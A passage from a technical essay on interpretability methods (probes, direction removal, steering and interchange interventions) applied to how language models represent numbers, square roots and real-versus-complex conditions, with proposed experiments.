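One objection to the main result is that the probe, rather than the model, could be comparing a with b. If the hidden state merely contained the two sizes, a linear probe could subtract log₂ b from log₂ a and check the sign, since subtraction is a weighted sum. For four of the seven models, however, the logistic probe was much more accurate on close pairs than any method based on predicted sizes or their ratio, so these models had probably made the comparison internally. For the other three, the probe may have made it.

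The gap between the probes and the models' answers is also less striking given how each was tested. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B ignored the values and almost always chose the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the prompt's worked example, Llama-2-7B switched too, always copying the position of the example's answer. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could compare numbers. All the models improved with more examples, although the small ones remained near chance on the closest pairs. The probes had no worked example in their prompt, but they were trained on 8,000 labelled pairs.

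Fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs used to train the probes raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent, closing most of the gap with the probes' average of 96.4. The training may have taught the models to make the comparison, or to report one they were already making.

In the second kind of fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model and the probe together. They minimised the usual error in predicting text plus 0.02 times the probe's error, which favoured hidden states that made the comparison easier for a probe to recover. Average accuracy rose to 94.8 per cent, 3.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a gain over the base models. About half of the gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which improved by 11 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse, and Llama-2-7B barely changed. With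 1,600 test questions, a score near 95 per cent has a standard error of about half a point, so those last two differences could be due to chance.

Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results come from artificial questions with a single template and no negative exponents, and that larger models may differ. They also did not change any hidden states while a model was answering, so they did not test whether the model used the information in them. The study does show that a model can score near chance on a question while its hidden states contain enough information to answer it. This makes an error on √(x²) weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

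### How far the information generalises

Probes for size that were fitted to one notation did not work well on the other. On the generated questions, a probe fitted to both decimals and scientific notation explained more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in log₂ size. But a probe fitted only to decimals explained 56 per cent of the variation for numbers in scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation explained 34 per cent for decimals. The probe fitted to both may therefore have combined two separate cues instead of using a single measure of size. On numbers from scientific papers, Mistral-7B's median error rose to 19 per cent.

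When a probe fails in a new setting, the material it was fitted to may be partly responsible. Štefánik and colleagues fitted probes to numbers in Llama 3.2 1B and tested them on numbers left out of the fitting. Probes fitted to artificial arithmetic did poorly on ordinary prose, while probes fitted to prose worked on both. A failed probe may therefore have learned an accidental feature of its fitting material, even if the model has a more general representation.

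Other evidence suggests that the representations can be limited. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues studied how models represent operations such as a + b and a × b. They looked for simple properties of the numbers a and b, algebraic properties of the operation, and the geometry of the space the numbers belong to. The models often stored a good deal of information, including which numbers divide a and b in the expression a × b. Some hidden states reproduced a patch of the ordinary two-dimensional plane. But the representations tended to be local and were not robust.

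A definition of √ has to cover every non-negative number. A representation that worked for familiar perfect squares but failed on other numbers would be closer to a collection of partial procedures. For comparing numbers, Yuchi and colleagues' results are good evidence that the model's internal states contain the relevant information within one kind of question, but Kvinge and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that this extends much further.

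### Right and wrong answers to one problem

If a model answers the same question correctly only some of the time, a researcher can check whether its hidden states differ between right and wrong answers. *Concept Probing in Large LLMs*, a personal project page, describes a small experiment of this kind with two models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B. The models had to find the largest rectangle with a given perimeter and, in a second problem, the speed at which a dropped ball hits the ground. Each model answered each of 200 paraphrases per problem 32 times. The experimenter then paired right answers with wrong answers to the same paraphrase, for about 630 pairs in total.

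One probe predicted which kind of equation a model was dealing with, such as perimeter or area. From a quarter of the way through the layers onward, it scored at least 0.94 out of 1, and its scores for right and wrong answers differed by at most about 0.03. Two measures of how the models represented the variables were also almost the same for right and wrong answers. The page concludes that the models had understood the problem and went wrong later, in the arithmetic or in producing the answer.

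The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. A model's hidden state at a given position depends only on the text up to that point, so the states over the shared question are identical whether the eventual answer is right or wrong. Only the states over the written solution can differ, and a probe there may be detecting the equation the model has just written. The experiment also measured only a few properties. Still, the design would suit √((−5)²), since a researcher could sample answers until a model had given both 5 and −5, then probe the steps that led to each.

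### A test with exact definitions

Comparing sizes involves no definition like that of √. The nearest existing test of definitions is in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026). Gangloff collected 101 mathematical structures, such as groups, rings and trees, and recorded which ones include others. For example, every field is a ring, but some rings, such as the integers, are not fields.

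Gangloff first tried a simpler method than probing. He averaged a model's hidden states over texts about one concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The resulting *concept vectors* reflected how closely two structures were related, but not which one included the other. Word statistics from the same texts captured this closeness at least as well. A probe on the hidden states did better, detecting whether a given object was an instance of a given structure. The same probe failed when given only word statistics.

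The direction of the relation matters for square roots too, because √9 is a solution of x² = 9 but not every solution is √9. A hidden state that encoded only that the text was about roots would not capture this. Gangloff's result suggests that such distinctions can be present in the hidden states even when a cruder method fails to detect them. But the model could have memorized that the integers form a ring without applying the definition of a ring. A stronger test would need objects that are not in the model's training data.

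### A proposed probe for the square root

No one appears to have probed a language model for the definition of √ or for the rule that real squares are never negative, so the designs that follow are proposals. The first contrasts √9 with the solutions of x² = 9, using prompts such as:

- "x² = 9 and y = √9. The possible values of y are" (one value, 3)
- "y² = 9 and x = √9. The possible values of y are" (two values, 3 and −3)

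Both prompts contain exactly the same symbols, so counting them cannot reveal the label. The researcher should also reverse the order of the equations in half of the prompts and ask about x and y equally often. The test should use numbers that were not used in the fitting, including some that are not perfect squares.

A probe could still succeed by detecting whether the letter in question is next to a root sign. After fitting it on √, the researcher should test it on other notations, such as sqrt(9), 9^½ and "the non-negative number whose square is 9", contrasted with "a number whose square is 9". If the probe still works, it is detecting something that the notations share. That might only be the number of possible values, so the test should include y = −√9, which also has one value, but a negative one. A probe fitted to separate √9 from both −√9 and the two solutions should then transfer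 to the new notations too.

A second probe would predict the value of √((a − b)²), which is |a − b|, for whole numbers a and b from 1 to 9. Unlike a comparison of two sizes, this value is hard for a linear probe to compute from a and b. If the hidden state contained a and b only separately, even a probe that could assign any score to each value of a and each value of b, then add the two scores, would explain at most 19 per cent of the variation in |a − b| across all 81 pairs. A much better prediction on new pairs would mean that the model had combined the numbers. The researcher should also apply the same probe to a − b. If it gives 5 for 3 − 8 as well as for √((3 − 8)²), it is detecting the distance between the numbers, which the model may compute with or without a root sign.

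The most useful cases are errors such as √((3 − 8)²) = −5. A researcher could train a probe to predict the sign of a result from expressions without roots, then confirm that it predicts a positive sign for roots the model evaluates correctly. If the probe still predicts a positive sign in the middle layers when the model answers incorrectly, that would suggest the model represented the right sign but failed to use it. A negative prediction would fit a stable misconception or a habit of cancelling the square, although the probe might instead be detecting the sign of 3 − 8 inside the root.

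### A proposed probe for squares of real numbers

For the other test case, each prompt would state that x is real and give an expression, and the label would be whether the expression must be non-negative. The square (x − 5)² must be, while (x − 5)³ is −1 at x = 4 and x² − 5 is −5 at x = 0. The last expression contains a square, so a probe that only detects the exponent 2 will get it wrong. After fitting, the researcher would change "real" to "complex" without refitting the probe. The correct labels are:

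| Expression | Must be non-negative for real x | Must be non-negative for complex x |
|---|---|---|
| (x − 5)² | Yes | No |
| (x − 5)³ | No | No |
| x² − 5 | No | No |
| x² − 10x + 25 | Yes | No |
| x² − 10x + 24 | No | No |
| abs(x − 5)² | Yes | Yes |

The fourth expression equals (x − 5)² but does not look like a square. The fifth is 1 less than the fourth, so it is −1 at x = 5. Neither should be used in the fitting. For complex x, (x − 5)² can be negative, since x = 5 + i gives i² = −1. The last row uses the absolute value, which is non-negative for complex numbers too. Without that row, a model could get every label in the complex column right by answering "no" whenever the word "complex" appears.

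If the probe gives the same answers after the change, it is detecting a feature of the expression that does not depend on the standing condition. If its answers change correctly, the hidden states reflect both the condition and the expression. The test would be informative about the models that dropped conditions when restating theorems, but outside researchers can run it only on models whose hidden states are available.

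### A property of one number and a definition

A probe that recovers "3 is non-negative" from a hidden state has found a property of one number. A model needs that information for many tasks unrelated to roots, and might represent it without connecting it to √. The definition of √ links the number under the root to one particular answer, and this link must hold for numbers and notations outside the probe's training data. Success on both root probes would be evidence that the model represents this link. Success on the squares probe would be evidence that the model also represents when the rule about squares applies.

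Even these results would not show that the model stores the definition as a single rule, since partial procedures that agreed on every test case could produce the same hidden states. They also would not show that the information affects the model's behaviour, which is one of Yetman's conditions for representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

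## Whether the model uses what can be read from its internal states

A hidden state can carry information that the model doesn't use in its answer. An untrained network is the clearest example. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, fitted a probe for the day of the year to saved copies of Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. On the copy saved before training, the probe explained 95.6 per cent of the variation. That copy could not answer questions, so it could not have been using the date to answer them. The probe could still distinguish March from June because a network with random parameters produces mostly distinct hidden states for different prompts.

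To test whether a trained model uses some information, researchers change the hidden state at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the output changes. They can remove the information, add more of it, or swap it for the corresponding information from another prompt.

### Removing a direction

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Let w be that direction, scaled to length 1. The product h·w measures how far the hidden state h extends along w, and projection subtracts that part:

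h′ = h − (h·w)w

Since w·w = 1, h′·w is 0 for every prompt, so a probe for the sign of x can no longer distinguish negative from positive. Researchers often conclude that the model needed this information if its answers then get worse, and that it didn't if they stay the same.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion is safe, because the information usually survives the projection. Suppose a hidden state records the sign of x twice, as (−1, −1) for a negative x and (1, 1) for a positive one, and the probe reads only the first number. The probe's direction is then w = (1, 0), and projecting it out turns the two states into (0, −1) and (0, 1). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the sign from the second number. The sign is still in the state whether the model's answers collapse, because later layers rely on the first number, or stay the same, because they rely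 on the second.

Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of ones and zeros has contained an odd number of ones so far. After projection, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. A stricter test repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats guessing. This required removing dozens of directions, and in many cases removing 100 of the 128 available was not enough.

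The stricter test reversed the result on two of the three tasks. Removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which suggested that the models did not need the information. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4 per cent. In one run, however, a model lost no accuracy even though linear probes could no longer detect the information. It may have been using the information in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

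The information also survives attempts to remove it from larger models. *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026) removed ten directions that identified the language of a mathematics problem. The original probe's accuracy fell to between 24 and 36 per cent in three of the models, but a retrained probe was still almost perfectly accurate.

Removing the directions a probe finds sometimes lowers a model's accuracy. *H-Probes* (2026) fitted probes for distances within a hierarchy and removed their directions while a model with 14 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. On problems the model had originally got right, accuracy fell by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 2.75 when random directions were removed. About half of the drop therefore came simply from disturbing the hidden state, so these experiments need a random control.

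### Adding a direction

Removal tests whether a model needs a direction. Adding tests whether more of it is enough to change the output. The formula is

h′ = h + mαw

where w again has length 1, α is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, and m sets the strength. With m = 0.1, the change is a tenth as long as a typical hidden state.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used this method to study whether models recognise unsolvable problems. Their dataset contained 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. For each of seven models, they fitted two probes to hidden states from the written solutions. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable.

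In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to count licence plates with two different letters and two different digits, but also with the two letters the same. It answered 1,170. The knowledge probe leaned towards "unsolvable", but the verbalization probe leaned strongly towards "solvable". Across the models, the knowledge probes scored between 0.66 and 0.87 and the verbalization probes between 0.83 and 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

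The names of the probes suggest more than the method can establish. The knowledge probe was trained on the correct labels, so it shows what an outsider can decode rather than what the model knows. The verbalization probe may partly detect words that the model has already written. Because both probes are imperfect, they would differ somewhat even if the model had a single representation.

Adding the directions gave better evidence about whether the models use this information, but the results differed between models. In Qwen3-4B, strong pushes along the verbalization direction, alone or combined with the knowledge direction, made the model reject roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the solvable problems, compared with 1 per cent normally, so the pushes could evidently make it say "unsolvable" whether or not that was true. Xiros and colleagues then applied the push only where the knowledge probe gave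 a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. This kept false alarms low, and the model still rejected many unsolvable problems. But because the probe determined when the push was applied, the improvement does not show that the model uses the same information on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 31B, the pushes changed what the probes detected but had no measurable effect on how often the models called a problem unsolvable.

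A model could fail in the same way on x² = −1, where x is real. Its hidden states might distinguish this equation from x² = 1 while it still writes x = ±1. This is only an analogy, because many of the unsolvable problems lacked information, whereas x² = −1 is complete and has a correct answer, which is that no real solution exists. The equation also becomes solvable if x may be complex, so a general signal that something is wrong with the problem would not be enough to answer it correctly.

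An equation that is false for one value also differs from an equation that no value can satisfy. For example, x² = 4 is false at x = 3 but true at x = 2, whereas no real number makes x² = −1 true. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a similar distinction in a model's hidden states for ordinary sentences. Its author will not call the pattern a concept without evidence that it generalises to new systems of rules and helps cause the model's judgements.

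### Swapping part of a hidden state

A swap gives a more exact prediction than removal or addition, because the new answer should be a particular one and not merely different. Feucht and colleagues used swaps to follow month calculations through Llama-3.1-8B. Take the prompts "three months after January" and "one month after July", whose answers are April and August. Three different swaps from the first prompt into the second should have three different results:

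- Swapping the starting month should give one month after January, which is February.
- Swapping the number of months should give three months after July, which is October.
- Swapping the result should give April.

The researchers searched every layer for components of up to eight dimensions that would have these effects. The first two swaps worked just before the main calculation in layer 18, and the third worked just after it. Neither February nor October is the answer to either original prompt, so copying an answer cannot explain those results. The swaps are much better evidence that the model uses its internal representations than the circles found in number representations.

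To swap a component, a researcher needs k directions u₁, …, uₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The part of a hidden state h that lies along them is

Ph = (h·u₁)u₁ + … + (h·uₖ)uₖ

Removing the component leaves h − Ph. Swapping it from a source prompt into a base prompt gives

h′ = h(base) − Ph(base) + Ph(source)

*Distributed alignment search* is a method for finding the directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which would work as follows for the square root:

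1. Write down a procedure that the model might follow, with an intermediate step. Here, the model finds the sign of the variable, then answers with the variable if it is positive and with its opposite if it is negative.
2. Choose a layer, a position in the text and the number of directions.
3. Pair up prompts. The base might be "x is positive. Simplify √(x²)" and the source "y is negative. Simplify √(y²)". Following the procedure on the base prompt, but with the source's sign, gives −x.
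4. Start with arbitrary directions, swap the component, and measure how far the model's output is from −x. Adjust the directions to reduce the error over many pairs, without changing the model itself.
5. Test the directions on new pairs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The prediction in step 3 differs from both original answers, x and −y, so the model cannot succeed by repeating either of them.

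### The date-reasoning study

Fadnavis and colleagues compared a probe's directions with directions they attributed to distributed alignment search. They asked models questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a probe could recover the day of the year almost perfectly, but removing the two directions the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Removing a four-dimensional component at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42 per cent to zero, while removing random four-dimensional components lowered it by an average of 0.04 points.

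They found the same collapse in three other models with up to 9 billion parameters, where accuracy fell from between 44 and 51 per cent to 6 per cent or less. Single-digit addition gave a similar result in Gemma 2 2B. The probe was perfectly accurate, and removing its directions did not lower the model's accuracy, but removing a four-dimensional component found for that task lowered it by 68 points. In all these tests, the two sets of directions were nearly at right angles to each other. That means little by itself, because two random planes in a space with 2,304 dimensions are about 88° apart on average.

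Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe finds information the model does not use in its computation. The probe result is weaker than it looks, for the reason Jiang gives. Removing two directions does not remove the date, and a model that correctly answers 99 must have used the two dates in some form. The experiment shows only that the model did not depend on those two directions.

The other half needs even more caution, because the researchers searched for four directions whose removal would lower the probability of the correct answer as much as possible, rather than training them on swaps. The collapse was therefore partly built into the method. The damage also went far beyond losing information about the dates. A model that guessed evenly among 365 durations would give the correct one a probability p of 1/365, for which −ln p is about 5.9. Removing the four directions raised −ln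 p by 69. The model's output no longer began with a whole number, so the intervention may have destroyed its ability to give a numerical answer.

Some evidence suggests that the component is specific to the task. Removing it did about a thirteenth as much damage on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars as on the calendar prompts, and repeated searches found similar sets of four directions. A better test would be to copy the component from one prompt into another. If it holds the number of days, the model should then answer the second prompt with the first prompt's duration.

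### A direction that yes-or-no answers do not express

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tried all of these methods on questions about cause and effect. The questions came with short stories, some of which contradicted common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a probe only on questions whose answers agreed with common sense, then tested it on 80 whose answers did not. In all eight models, the probe recovered the answer that the story supported at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0 and 52.5 per cent of the time.

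The interventions gave mixed results. For 30 pairs of opposite questions, removing the direction reduced the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's next-word predictions for the two questions by 96.3 per cent, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. This suggests that the model uses the direction, but these questions all agreed with common sense, and the model had trouble with the ones that contradicted it. On those, changing the hidden state along the direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

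Ding and Zhang then took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state at the last position with one from a matching common-sense question. This corrected 24 of the answers. Random replacements did much worse, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. But the replacement came from one of the model's last layers and probably already contained the other question's answer. Each question had only two possible answers, so any change that reversed a wrong answer corrected it. The swap therefore shows that an answer can be transferred, but it provides little evidence about whether the model used the information that the probe had found.

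Changing the answer format gave better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8 per cent of the time when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B, one pointing from cause to effect and the other from effect to cause, but 26.3 per cent of the time when answering the ordinary yes-or-no question. The model could evidently use the information to choose an arrow, but not reliably to answer yes or no. Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the direction found by their main probe partly reflects the question's format, and that probes fitted on one template often transferred poorly to another.

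A score of 98.8 per cent is hard to explain if the model lacks a concept of causal direction. The second view's explanation, that common sense overrides the answer the model has worked out, fits better. The model could also be using different partial procedures for choosing an arrow and for answering "yes" or "no".

### Whether a match can be too easy to find

How strongly a successful swap suggests that the model follows the researcher's procedure depends on which mappings from hidden states to the procedure's steps are allowed. Ordinary alignment search allows only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm.

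The theorem makes five assumptions. There must be no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, which is true of text. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and for each output, every layer must have some possible hidden state that would produce it. The network must have enough neurons, suitably arranged, to match the steps of the algorithm, and it must solve the task.

Under those assumptions, a hidden state identifies the prompt that produced it. A complicated enough mapping can therefore work out the prompt, calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires, and after a swap choose a hidden state that makes the network produce the predicted answer. The network's answers then match the algorithm's perfectly, but the mapping has done the algorithm's calculations. For √, the mapping could calculate the sign of x even if the model never does.

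Experiments with actual networks showed that this problem occurs in practice. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues matched Pythia models to a simple algorithm for this task that checks the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the match was perfect even for untrained networks with random parameters. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

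One reply is to allow only simple mappings and check that they fail when they should. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) searched for a single direction that affects how a model treats a year relative to the present. It ran the same search on a network with random parameters as a control, because a good match there would mean that the method can produce one even when the network has learned nothing. Researchers who allow only simple mappings may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

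Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples or that the learned version would work on others. Such a test helps only if the new inputs differ enough from those examples. Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on prompts they had kept out of the fitting, and the flexible mappings still matched untrained networks. A mapping fitted on √(x²) should therefore be tested on different notation and different kinds of question, as well as new letters.

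Even linear searches can support several explanations at once. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tested three rival accounts of how models choose pronouns and found a component for each in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, an account based on which person the pronoun belongs to scored 0.78, and one based on stereotypes scored 0.74. The models may have several mechanisms, as the view based on partial procedures would predict, or the search may be too permissive. Jiang also cites work showing that a swap can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. A successful swap therefore shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from what it does by itself.

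### A proposed swap between real and complex numbers

No one appears to have tried a swap on either of the two test cases. The following experiment would test whether a model uses the condition that x is real. Each prompt starts with "Let x be a real number" or "Let x be a complex number" and then asks a yes-or-no question. The correct answers are:

| Question | x is real | x is complex |
|---|---|---|
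| Can x² equal −1? | No | Yes |
| Is √(x²) always equal to abs(x)? | Yes | No |
| Is x² + 1 always greater than 0? | Yes | No |
| Is (−x)² always equal to x²? | Yes | Yes |
| Can abs(x) equal −1? | No | No |

For complex x, the second statement fails at x = i and the third at x = 2i, where x² + 1 is −3.

The researcher would use alignment search to find a small component that changes the answer to the first question, using versions of that question with other negative numbers, such as −7. The researcher would then keep the component's directions fixed for the other four questions. If "complex" replaces "real", the first answer should change from "no" to "yes", the next two from "yes" to "no", and the last two should stay the same. A component that only pushed the model towards "yes" would fail the second, third and fifth questions, and one that reversed every answer would fail the last two.

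The swap should take place at an early layer, from the word "real" or "complex" to the end of the opening sentence. Hidden states at these positions cannot contain the answer because the question comes later in the prompt, which avoids the main weakness of the whole-state swap in the causal study. Using an early layer also limits how much information about the original condition can reach the rest of the prompt before the swap.

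Replacing the entire state at that point would be much the same as editing the word in the prompt. The component therefore has to be small, and it has to work with wording that the researcher did not use to find it. One test would use "x ∈ ℝ" and "x ∈ ℂ", the symbols for real and complex numbers. Another would put the "complex" component into a prompt where x is a temperature, which implies a real number without using the word. The same search should fail on an untrained copy of the model, and random components of the same size should have little effect.

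The researcher should first ask all the questions without any swap. A model that thinks √(x²) = abs(x) for complex numbers too will give the same answer under either condition, so a swap that leaves this answer unchanged reveals nothing new. For questions that the model usually answers correctly, the three views predict:

| View | Other questions | New wording | Strengthening the correct condition after an error |
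|---|---|---|---|
| No settled concept | Little better than a random component | Little or no transfer | No consistent effect |
| Concept present but its use fails | All change or stay the same as they should | Transfers | Corrects many errors on all the questions |
| Many partial procedures | Some change correctly and others do not | Works for some notations | Corrects errors on some questions only |

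For the last column, the researcher strengthens the component for the condition stated in the prompt. A model may answer that x² + 1 is always greater than 0 even when the prompt states that x is complex. If the model represented that condition but gave it too little weight, strengthening the "complex" component should correct the error. The change should not affect the answer about (−x)².

Failure on the other questions would be evidence for partial procedures only if the search could find a separate component for each of those questions. If it found none, the condition might be stored in a form that a linear swap cannot change. Success on every question would not completely rule out partial procedures, because several of them could use the same record of whether x is real.

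Changing the model's representation of a quantity's sign would test the definition of √ more directly. A researcher could find the component that represents sign using "x is positive. Simplify √(x²)", then replace it with the version for a negative quantity while the model answers "t is greater than 5. Simplify √((t − 5)²)". The answer should change from t − 5 to 5 − t if the model uses the same link between sign and root in both problems. If it has a separate procedure for each kind of expression, the replacement should change the answer only to the first problem.
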